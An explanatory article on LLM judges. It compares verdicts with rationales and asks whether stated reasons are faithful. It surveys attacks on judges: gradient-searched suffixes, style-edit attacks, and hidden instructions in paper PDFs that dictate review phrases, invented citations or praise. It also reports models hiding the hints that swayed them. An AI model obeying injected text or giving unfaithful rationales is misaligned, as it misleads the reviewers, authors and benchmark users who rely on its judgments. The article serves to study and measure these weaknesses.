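# LLM judges' verdicts and rationales: attacks on each, and whether the rationale gives the real reasons

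## What an LLM judge produces: a verdict and a rationale

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text or chooses the best of several. Its output usually has two parts, a verdict and a rationale. The verdict is a score, a label or a choice between candidates. The rationale is the judge's written justification for the verdict, and it can come before or after it. Judges that run on reasoning models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer.

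Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the procedure in one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material being evaluated, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, sometimes worked examples), $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation it produces. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the model receives $C$ and $x$ together as one input.

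LLM judges are best known for their use in benchmarks. Open-ended questions have no single right answer that a program could check, and human voting is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

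Judges also supply the training signal for other models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The judge can label which response is preferable, and those labels train a reward model, or the judge's output can serve directly as the reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, uses the judge's output directly as the reward, and the judge evaluates responses against a rubric, a set of written criteria. A generative reward model is a judge that supplies the training signal and also writes a rationale.

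LLM judges are also used for screening. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that generate several responses and use a judge to filter them as the system runs. Peer review has begun to use language models too. The AI conference AAAI has a pilot program for machine-written reviews, in which humans make all the decisions, according to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

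These uses depend on different parts of the output. A training run needs only the score, so a bad rationale does little direct harm if the score is sound. A program committee reads the rationale, so a misleading one can do damage even if nobody looks at the score.

### Scoring one text and comparing two

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges by how many texts they evaluate at once: one (pointwise), two (pairwise) or more (listwise). The choice between scoring and comparing depends partly on how many judgments each requires. The number of pairs grows quadratically, so comparing every pair takes 45 judgments per question for 10 systems and 4,950 for 100. Scoring requires fewer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between answers, and that absolute scores probably shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

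When a judge compares two answers, one has to come first, and the order can change the verdict. Feng and colleagues gave three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts differed in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Those are small models, but even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best performers in the study, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of hard pairs.

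### One comparison, from prompt to output

In their standard prompt, for example, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and not to favour an answer for its position, length or the name of its author. The model must first compare the two answers in a short explanation and then give its verdict as a single letter in a fixed format, so that a program can extract it. The user's question and the two answers come after these instructions.

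The question in this case was about business etiquette in Japan, and each answer was a list of seven points. Only answer A covered dress code and learning a few phrases of Japanese, and only answer B covered formal meetings and indirect communication. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first, and described it as more detailed and wider in range. It cited the dress code and language advice when A came first, and titles, eye contact and communication style when B did.

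Most of the details in both rationales match the texts. Neither rationale mentions order, although order was the only thing the experimenters changed. A single pair of runs could reflect chance, but order also seemed to affect verdicts in the wider test. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, favoured the first answer 30% of the time and favoured the second 5% of the time.

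### Before the verdict or after it

Most language models write from left to right, and each new token (a word or piece of a word) depends only on the text before it. A rationale that follows the verdict therefore cannot have caused it. The rationale might still accurately describe what caused the verdict, but it may also be post-hoc rationalization, which means justifying a decision with reasons that did not produce it.

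Asking for a rationale can affect the verdict even when the verdict comes first, because the request precedes everything the judge writes. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate news summaries and measured how well its ratings correlated with human ones. For coherence, the correlation was 0.344 when the model gave only a score, 0.557 when it gave a score and then explained it, and 0.635 when it analyzed first. To explain why asking for an explanation helped even when the score came first, Chiang and Lee guess that a model that must explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain. Neither order was reliably better, since rating first gave the higher correlation for relevance.

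A rationale written before the verdict can influence it, but the order alone does not show that it did. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning that models wrote before answering, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

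The text a judge writes sometimes changes its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked small open-weight judges for a one-character answer and let them keep writing. In a few outputs, the judge opened with one letter but concluded in favor of the other: 5.5% for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. On another 924 pairs, the judge would not have opened with a verdict in at least one of the two answer orders. When the experimenters forced a choice at the first token on these pairs, the verdict flipped with the order of the answers 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% after the judge had written its text. The writing made these verdicts less dependent on order, but their accuracy stayed near chance either way.

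The argument from order also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Masked diffusion models fill in all positions of a text over many passes, so a sentence near the top may have been written last. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) tested one such model, LLaDA-8B, on fact-checking. The model settled on a verdict within the first few passes, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. When Devasier held a wrong verdict in place and had the model fill in the justification, the justification contradicted the verdict in 44% of cases and rationalized it in the other 56%.

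### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

People who call a rationale "good" may mean that it is faithful, plausible or correct. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reports what produced the verdict, plausibility is how convincing readers find it, and correctness is whether what it says about the texts is true. Most later work distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their worst case, a human judge in court relies on a model's prediction of reoffending because the explanation sounds right, although the model reached its prediction some other way.

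Each property can occur without the other two. The rationales below are invented, for the two answers on Japanese etiquette.

| Rationale, and what really decided the verdict | Faithful | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is better because it has more bullet points." The judge miscounted and chose on that basis. | yes | no | no |
| "A is better because B leaves out business cards." The order of the answers decided. | no | yes, until someone rereads B | no |
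| "A is better because its list opens with bowing." The order of the answers decided. | no | no | yes |

GPT-4's actual rationales for that pair were plausible and largely correct, but apparently unfaithful. This is hard to catch because a reader who checks the stated facts finds little wrong.

In another case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's rationale was incorrect. GPT-4 was judging two answers to a question about the total cost of some books. One answer said $115 and the other said $295, but the right total was $280. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and gave the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When it was asked the question without the two answers, it got $280. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answers misled it. If so, the $295 came from the answer it was judging and not from the arithmetic in its rationale.

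The three properties need different tests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure only plausibility, because people who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also should not depend on the right answers, because a rationale can be a faithful account of how a judge went wrong. Usefulness is weak evidence of faithfulness too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust it, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its decisions.

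*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a check of whether the judge's rationale is correct. A second model reads the question, both answers and the rationale, and decides whether the rationale names a specific, substantive difference in favour of the better answer. Generic praise scores zero, and the check covers only cases where the judge chose correctly. A judge's rationales could all pass this check without having played any part in its verdicts.

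One partial test of faithfulness needs no access to the "real" reasons. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from an example in which GPT-4 had to justify calling a hotel review genuine and also to justify calling it fake. Both explanations cited the review's very positive language. Either one would convince on its own, but evidence that supports both verdicts cannot explain why the model chose one of them. Their measure asks how far an explanation $e$ shifts the model's odds towards its own answer $a$ to a question $q$:

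$$C'(e) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q, e)}{P(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(\neg a \mid q)}$$

By this measure, 62% to 86% of the explanations from three open-weight models were inconsistent. Passing the test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation passes every test, because an explanation always simplifies the computation it describes. They recommend measuring faithfulness by degree rather than marking it yes or no in a table.

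### How researchers came to doubt stated reasons

In the best-known test of whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons, the experimenter records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, asks again with a hint towards a different option, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. The experimenter then checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using hints such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these hints systematically swayed the models' answers while the explanations gave other grounds. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

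Young's own runs on 12 open-weight reasoning models gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of answer texts, according to a keyword count. This difference matters when users see the rationale but not the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they sampled 16 explanations per question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 0.9 for one small model. Extra samples made little difference for hints in the prompt's metadata, so the objection accounts for only some of the omissions. For an LLM judge, the equivalent of a hint is a cue, meaning information that should not affect the verdict, such as a label naming the author.

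### Who can attack a judge

Anyone who writes text that the judge reads can try to influence it. On a benchmark, this includes the developers of the systems being compared, and in peer review, the researchers who submit papers. In training, the model being trained writes the text, and it can drift towards whatever the judge over-rewards without anyone intending an attack. None of this requires access to the judge's weights or instructions.

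An LLM judge receives its instructions and the material it evaluates as one input, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, the material contains text that the model treats as an instruction or a rule. Al Masoud and colleagues list a 2024 attack of this kind, by Shi and colleagues, that makes a judge select the response the attacker chose.

An attacker can also sway a judge without giving it instructions. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained numbered lists with rephrased copies of the list items, which added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. The padding affected the stated reasons as well as the verdict. On a question about molecular biology, GPT-3.5's rationale described the repetition as a "more comprehensive explanation".

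## Attacks aimed at the verdict and attacks aimed at the justification

Padding an answer changed both GPT-3.5's verdict and its stated reasons, but an attacker may care about only one of them. A developer might want to change the verdict to climb a leaderboard, while someone trying to mislead the readers of a review would want to change the reasons. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) wrote a separate objective for each aim and tried both on the same judges. The attack on the verdict succeeded about twice as often as the attack on the justification, their word for the rationale. However, the study counted only changed verdicts, so it cannot show that rationales are harder to manipulate.

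### The two objectives

The judge receives a question $x$ and two answers, $a$ and $b$, and the attacker controls only $b$. The attacker appends a short suffix of tokens $\delta$ to $b$, so the judge reads $b \oplus \delta$. Maloyan and colleagues class this as prompt injection, although a suffix found by computer search need not be an instruction or even make sense.

The Comparative Undermining Attack looks for the suffix that maximizes the probability of the target verdict minus the probability of its rival:

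$$\max_{\delta}\Big(\mathbb{P}(V_b \mid x, a, b\oplus\delta) - \mathbb{P}(V_a \mid x, a, b\oplus\delta)\Big)$$

$V_b$ is the verdict that $b$ is better and $V_a$ the verdict that $a$ is better. The value runs from −1 to 1. If the judge has to pick one of the two answers, the probabilities sum to 1 and the expression reduces to $2\,\mathbb{P}(V_b) - 1$, so subtracting $\mathbb{P}(V_a)$ doesn't change which suffix scores highest. It can if the judge can also call a tie, because moving 0.1 of probability from the tie to $V_b$ raises the value by 0.1, while moving it from $V_a$ to $V_b$ raises the value by 0.2. The search then favours suffixes that take probability from $V_a$.

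The Justification Manipulation Attack has three terms:

$$\max_{\delta}\Big(\sum_{t\in\mathcal{P}} q_t - \sum_{t\in\mathcal{N}} q_t + \mathbb{P}(V_b \mid x, a, b\oplus\delta)\Big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the word $t$ appears in the justification when $b$ carries the suffix. $\mathcal{P}$ is a list of praising words such as "coherent" and "accurate", and $\mathcal{N}$ is a list of critical words such as "incorrect" and "irrelevant". The first sum is the expected number of distinct praising words in the justification, and the second is the expected number of distinct critical words. The last term is the probability of the target verdict, so the attack also partly targets the verdict.

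The three terms are unweighted, so the verdict can be a minor part of the objective. If the list had ten praising words, the first sum could reach 10, while the verdict term can never exceed 1. A suffix that produced two praising words on average and gave the target verdict a probability of 0.1 would score 2.1. Another that produced half a praising word on average and raised that probability to 0.9 would score only 1.4. The search would keep the first suffix, even though the judge would still choose the other answer.

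### What the experiment found

The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct, two open 3-billion-parameter models. The questions and answer pairs came from the MT-Bench human judgments, a dataset in which people had already picked the better answer. Maloyan and colleagues found their suffixes with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method that swaps tokens to improve a chosen objective. They defined the attack success rate as the percentage of all attempts in which the judge switched its verdict to the answer with the suffix.

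For comparison, they also added random text of the same length, successful suffixes with their tokens shuffled, and fixed persuasive text written by hand. Their last comparison was with JudgeDeceiver, the 2024 attack by Shi and colleagues.

| Text added to the answer | Verdicts switched, Qwen2.5-3B | Verdicts switched, Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled tokens from successful suffixes | 2.8% | 3.1% |
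| Fixed persuasive text | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Suffix from the justification attack | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Suffix from the verdict attack | 31.2% | 32.4% |

Random text almost never switched a verdict, so the extra length does not explain the effect. Shuffling the tokens removed most of the effect, so their order matters as well as the choice of tokens. Both optimized attacks clearly beat the handwritten text.

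The success rates may depend partly on the position of the attacked answer, because small judges often change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. Maloyan and colleagues always added the suffix to answer $b$ and did not repeat the test with the answers in the other order. The paper also gives neither the number of attempts nor any error margins.

It is also unclear who could carry out the attack. Maloyan and colleagues write that the search works with black-box access, without seeing the model's internals, as long as the attacker can see output probabilities. But the method they describe computes gradients with respect to the suffix's tokens, which requires the model's weights. With output probabilities alone, an attacker could compare finished suffixes but not compute the gradients. In their discussion, they are more careful and tie the verdict attack's advantage to white-box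 access or good partial access. The results therefore apply most directly to open judges, or to an attacker who optimizes the suffix on an open model and hopes it also works on the target judge.

### What a count of verdicts leaves out

The recorded success rates for both attacks count only switched verdicts, not changes to the justification. If the justification attack had made the judge praise $b$ every time but still choose $a$, it would have worked perfectly on the text and its recorded success rate would have been zero. The 15.2% for Qwen2.5-3B is how often the verdict switched when the search was also trying to change the wording. The verdict attack may also have altered many justifications without those changes being counted.

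The lower figure has at least two other possible explanations. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that the verdict attack has a simpler and more direct objective. The missing weights could also explain it, since the search could get most of its reward from praising words without changing the verdict. Either could produce the gap even if rationales were very easy to manipulate.

The study also cannot show that changing the justification helps to switch the verdict. The justification attack beat the fixed persuasive text by about ten percentage points, but its objective includes a term that directly rewards the target verdict. No run left that term out, so it alone might account for every switch. The added praise could have influenced the verdict only if the judge wrote its justification first, and the paper does not specify the order.

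Even a count of the listed words would have been a poor measure of the justification. The paper describes praise "related to the target answer", but its formula doesn't tie words to either answer. For example, the invented rationale "Answer A is accurate and coherent, and answer B is neither" contains two praising words and no critical ones, so it scores 2 on the lists, although it is entirely in favour of A. "B leaves out nothing important" is a compliment to B but scores 0. A judge could also replace a true reason with a false one without changing any of the listed words. Attackers have more direct ways to shape reasons, such as injecting evaluation criteria or hiding instructions to reviewers in a submitted paper.

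Maloyan and colleagues nevertheless write that attacks on the judge's reasoning cause "a more profound change in behavior". No measurement in the study supports this. Testing the claim would require comparing the judge's justifications with and without the suffix.

### Newer attacks on stronger judges

Later work attacks stronger judges and reaches higher success rates, but it mostly uses the same kind of measure. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports success rates of up to 73.8% for an attack that needs no access to the judge's weights. It sorts attacks by mechanism into instructive attacks, which inject a direct command, and content attacks, which manipulate the content to shift the verdict. Maloyan also defines a robustness measure for generated text, based on how far a model's token-by-token output probabilities move when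 the input changes slightly. However, he treats judging as a task with discrete output and measures attacks on judges by the judges' verdicts.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested short token sequences on judges that give a yes-or-no verdict. The sequences raised the false positive rate, the share of answers a judge accepts when it should reject them, above 90% in 22 of 24 test settings across six judges. They also worked on a reward model that outputs only a number and so has no rationale to attack.

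#### RobustJudge

The broadest of these studies is *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test framework called RobustJudge. The framework covers 15 attacks, 8 defenses and judges including GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, on tasks from translation to mathematics. Each test starts from a deliberately poor answer that should get a low score or lose to a good reference answer.

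An attack can accidentally improve the answer, and then a higher score is deserved. To allow for this, Li and colleagues subtract the change in quality from the change in score:

$$\text{iSDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(0.1\,(s_i - \hat{s}_i) - (e_i - \hat{e}_i)\Big)$$

For test case $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ and $s_i$ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack. $\hat{e}_i$ and $e_i$ come from a separate quality measure that ranges from 0 to 1. For translations, this measure is a program that compares the answer with a reference translation. The factor 0.1 puts both changes on the same scale, and $N$ is the number of cases.

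When the judge scores single answers, the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the term inside the sum is positive. An attack can therefore count as a success even if the score stays the same. For example, if the judge gives 3 out of 10 both times and the injected text lowers the measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35, the term is +0.05. This is arguably reasonable, since a good judge should have given the worse text a lower score. But the success rate is then not the share of scores that changed, and it counts a very small difference as much as a large one.

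Seven attacks had an average success rate of 82.8% against GPT-5, but the average iSDR was 0.118, or a little over one point on the ten-point scale. For gpt-oss-120B the figures were 92.1% and 0.256. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed GPT-5's decisions often but its scores only a little. The average iSDR supports the claim about scores better than the success rate supports the claim about decisions.

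When the judge compares two answers, an attack is measured by how often the judge fails to choose the reference, over both answer orders. The most effective attack, which combines several simpler ones, reached 51.1% on translation by this measure, compared with 94.6% when the judge scored single answers. The pairwise figure includes any mistakes the judge would have made without an attack, so it can overstate the attack's effect.

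Two of the three standard prompts in RobustJudge require an explanation from the judge. Under one attack, Llama-3.1-8B failed in 6.7% of comparisons with the plain prompt, which does not ask for an explanation, and in 0% and 73.3% with the two that do. The prompts also differ in other ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of explaining, but they show that requiring an explanation does not guarantee protection. The study's metrics do not cover the content of the explanations.

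#### Changing the style of an answer

In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) attacked five judges, including o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, by restyling answers. Their attack, BITE, chooses from eight kinds of edit. A helper model applies the edit, the judge scores the result, and BITE learns from the score which edits that judge rewards. It has 25 rounds per answer and has access only to the scores.

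Yang and colleagues describe the edits as preserving meaning. That seems fair for added formatting or emojis, but it is less convincing for an invented book citation or a claim that most earlier evaluators liked the answer. GPT-5 rated how well each edit preserved meaning on a scale from −1 to 1, and the invented citation scored lowest, at 0.717.

When a judge compares two answers, an attack succeeds if the verdict flips in the attacker's favour. The table gives success rates on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, separately for factual and open-ended questions.

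| Change to the answer | AlpacaEval, factual | AlpacaEval, open-ended | Arena-Hard, factual | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity | 32.7% | 27.7% | 54.0% | 39.9% |
| Repeated rewrites | 49.5% | 45.6% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Style edits chosen at random | 64.7% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 74.9% |
| Style edits chosen by BITE | 69.5% | 65.0% | 76.9% | 79.4% |

The first row is a baseline for the last. A single rewrite for fluency and clarity, with no attempt to learn the judge's tastes, succeeded in 28% to 54% of comparisons. When the judges scored single answers, where a gain of at least one point counts as success, the rewrite succeeded in 55% to 70% of cases. Some of those rewrites may have been better answers. On Arena-Hard's factual questions, BITE beat repeated rewriting by only 7 percentage points, so most of its 76.9% success rate there would have occurred without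 the style edits.

Yang and colleagues looked at the judges' explanations once, as a possible way to detect the attack. A second model rated how much each explanation focused on style, from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a detection. This method was useless as a detector, because it flagged about 80% of explanations on AlpacaEval with or without the attack, and on Arena-Hard it flagged 6.4% without the attack and 2.8% with it. Yang and colleagues also say that the explanations of attacked answers come across as more genuine, but the second model rated only the focus on style, so an explanation could change completely, or give false reasons, and keep the same rating.

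They also ran JudgeDeceiver on three smaller judges. With its full budget of 600 steps, it raised scores by 1.0 on Llama-3-8B and by 2.0 on Qwen3-8B, but did not raise them on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace first. They attribute this failure to JudgeDeceiver optimizing the first tokens of the response, where a reasoning model has not yet reached its verdict. BITE still raised the DeepSeek judge's scores by about 2.0, so the reasoning trace did not make the judge robust.

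#### Attack studies that examine rationales

The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues includes rationales in its definition of a judge's output, but the success measures in its table of nine attack studies all concern verdicts, scores or their downstream effects, such as false positives and win rates.

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes attacks on models that moderate hate speech, in which the attacker disputes a correct decision in the style of a human annotator. The researchers then had Qwen3-8B explain what had happened and sorted the explanations by hand into three groups: those that acknowledged a change of view, those that reread the content, and those that kept to the original view. Under the attack that combined two kinds of argument, 60.5% of explanations on one dataset acknowledged a change and 29.0% kept to the original view.

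The model wrote these rationales afterwards, on request, in response to a prompt that showed its first decision, the attack and its final decision. They therefore show how the model explains a change when someone points it out, but not whether the attack altered the rationale that a judge would have written with its verdict.

### Four possible outcomes

An experimenter has to record the judge's verdict and rationale for every case, with and without the attack, to find out what the attack does to each. There are four possible outcomes, because the attack can change the verdict, the rationale, both or neither. The following example and its numbers are invented. A judge compares two answers about backing up a laptop. Without an attack it chooses A, "because only A says to test the backup". The attacker then changes answer B, and the experimenter repeats this kind of test on 200 pairs of answers.

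| Verdict | Rationale | What the judge might write after the attack | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| changed | changed | "B is better. It is clearer and more accurate." | 60 |
| changed | unchanged | "B is better. Only A says to test the backup." | 10 |
| unchanged | changed | "A is better. B is clearer and more accurate, but A is longer." | 50 |
| unchanged | unchanged | "A is better. Only A says to test the backup." | 80 |

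The verdict changed in 60 + 10 = 70 of the 200 cases (35%), and the rationale changed in 60 + 50 = 110 (55%). The rationale changed in 50 of the 130 cases (38%) where the verdict stayed the same. An ordinary success rate counts only verdict changes, so it would be 35%, and all 50 of these cases would count as failed attacks.

The outcomes do different kinds of harm. A leaderboard that uses only verdicts would be wrong in the first two rows and unaffected by the third. A person who reads the rationales might notice the error in the second row, where the reason contradicts the choice, but would probably miss the one in the first. In the third row, the attack doesn't change the verdict, but the rationale misleads the reader about B and about why A won.

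Calculating how often the rationale changed when the verdict did not requires case-by-case results as well as the two separate rates. With 70 changed verdicts and 110 changed rationales among 200 cases, both could have changed in anywhere from 0 to 70 cases. The share of unchanged verdicts with a changed rationale could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 85%.

### What such a measurement needs

To interpret an attack's success rate, we first need to know how often the judge's decision changes without an attack. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this by sending unchanged inputs to several judges again. The language-model judges, which included GPT-6 Astra, changed their decisions in 4.0% to 8.6% of cases. A 5% attack success rate on such a judge may therefore reflect only this variation.

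Variation matters even more when the attacker gets many tries and keeps the best result, as in BITE. If each repeat had an independent 5% chance of flipping a verdict in the attacker's favour, 25 repeats would flip it at least once in $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%, of cases. Real flips probably cluster in close cases, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be large. Comparing BITE with repeated rewriting is fairer than looking at its raw success rate because both methods get the same number of tries. A further control would be to resubmit the original answer 25 times.

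Rationales need their own repeat runs, because a model can word the same reason in many ways. Suppose that in the invented example, repeat runs without an attack changed the rationale in 30% of the cases where the verdict stayed the same. The attack would then account for about 8 of the 38 percentage points. With only 130 such cases, the sampling error is about 8 points in either direction, so that effect could be due to chance.

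How often the rationale "changes" also depends on how change is defined. A measure of wording would count almost every rationale as changed, since *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations even where the verdict was the same. It would be more informative to record which reasons each rationale gives, which answer each reason favours and whether it is true. The people or models who do this should not know the verdict or which rationales came from attacked inputs, since knowing that the judge switched to B makes it easy to find new praise for B in the rationale.

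The clean and attacked versions should go to the judge at the same time. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge changed its labels between scoring rounds although the researchers had changed nothing, and they had to score the affected comparisons again in a single day. An experimenter who scored the clean answers one week and the attacked answers the next could mistake such a change for the effect of an attack.

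Harmless edits are a separate control from repeat runs, because any change to an answer may affect the judge. Random text of the same length is a reasonable comparison for an optimized suffix, and an ordinary rewrite is a reasonable comparison for a style attack. This control is especially important for rationales, because a good judge should change its rationale in response to some edits. If a judge remarks that answer B ends in meaningless characters, its rationale has changed for a good reason. The judge should make the same remark about random text, so the comparison helps separate a response to odd-looking text from a successful manipulation. Each pair should also appear in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second answer is not mistaken for an effect of the attack.

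With those controls, Maloyan and colleagues' comparison would be worth repeating. Both attacks would need separate scores for changed verdicts and changed rationales, and the justification attack would also need a version whose objective leaves out the target verdict. If that version still changed verdicts, it would suggest that attacking the rationale's wording also affects the decision. If it changed many rationales but few verdicts, an attacker could rewrite a judge's reasons while the usual success rate stayed close to zero.

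## Attacks that supply the judge's wording or its reasons

Maloyan and colleagues' justification attack used a computer search to get words of praise into a rationale. An attacker can also make requests in ordinary language, using text hidden in the document the judge reads. The attacker can dictate a few words of the rationale, offer a false rule for deciding, or dictate the verdict and leave the judge to find reasons for it. These approaches differ in how easily a reader of the rationale could notice them.

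### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The organizers of the machine learning conference ICML 2026 used hidden text to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did. They added an instruction to the PDF of every submitted paper, where a language model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review, and it contained no request for a score.

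*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post by the organizers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, the instruction worked more than 80% of the time on most models.

The search flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. As a result, the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing because the conference requires it of some authors. The other 108 were not reviewing on behalf of an active submission. The organizers also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

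#### Why chance matches are rare

Because the penalties were so severe, the organizers had to be sure that a human reviewer would not use the phrases by coincidence. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the method they used. Its guarantee depends on choosing the phrase at random and requires no assumption about how people write.

Suppose that people wrote all the reviews, and that each paper has one phrase drawn at random from a list $\mathcal{W}$. Let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if review $i$ happens to contain phrase $j$, and 0 otherwise. The probability of flagging at least one of these reviews is then limited by

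$$P(\text{any false flag}) \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} X_{ij}$$

The double sum counts how often phrases from the list occur naturally in the reviews. One version of the method uses 1,200 possible opening phrases. If 12 out of 10,000 human reviews happened to begin with one of them, the chance of any false accusation would be at most 12/1,200, or 1%. If there are too many natural matches, the method sets aside some reviews or phrases before checking which phrase belongs to which paper.

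With a standard correction for multiple tests, the test could never flag anything. To keep the overall risk at 1% across 10,000 reviews, the correction would allow each review a risk of one in a million. But with 1,200 phrases, the risk for a review that contains one of them can't go below one in 1,200.

ICML's use of two phrases makes coincidences much rarer. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs. A human review that happened to contain ten of the phrases would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the paper's own pair would be about one in 320 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the no-LLM policy at 0.0001. That figure covers coincidences but not other causes, such as a reviewer noticing the hidden text and mentioning it, so people also inspected every flagged review.

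Tests on real reviews support the guarantee. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, report no false positives among 28,028 human-written reviews from 2021 and 10,022 from 2024.

#### What the phrases missed

The search probably missed many reviewers who used a language model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers who were not allowed to use one said they had, in an anonymous survey after the conference's review process. Respondents may not be typical, and some may have used a model in ways that leave no phrase in the review, such as asking it to explain the paper. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and paste the output into the review form. The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period.

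NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used the same approach in 2026, and some of its reviewers saw the hidden text. One of them, Sören Auer, found it when he converted a PDF to a Word document, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He assumed the paper's authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection when he found similar text in a second paper.

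Another NeurIPS reviewer, Sara Atito, told The Transmitter that she found the same prompt in all four of the papers she was reviewing. If the phrases were also the same, the error guarantee would not apply, because it depends on a separate random choice for each paper. One of the reported phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write.

#### Control over wording alone

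The ICML method shows how easily hidden text can control part of an LLM judge's rationale. It also measures what Maloyan and colleagues left out, by checking whether a given phrase appears in the review. However, this check cannot show whether the hidden instruction also affected the score. The verdict most likely stays the same while the rationale changes slightly, but confirming that would require comparing reviews of the same papers with and without the instruction.

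The added words can also be false. In one version of the method, Rao and colleagues had models open their reviews by claiming to follow a publication whose author and year were chosen at random. On average, 98.6% of the reviews contained the invented citation, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. An instruction in the document thus made the models misstate what their assessments were based on.

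### Hidden requests for praise

Authors have used the same technique to ask for good reviews. *Publish to Perish* (2025) recounts that in June 2025, people found hidden text in several preprints, clearly meant to influence language models used as reviewers. These requests usually concern the rationale as well as the score, because they ask the model to be positive and leave out criticism.

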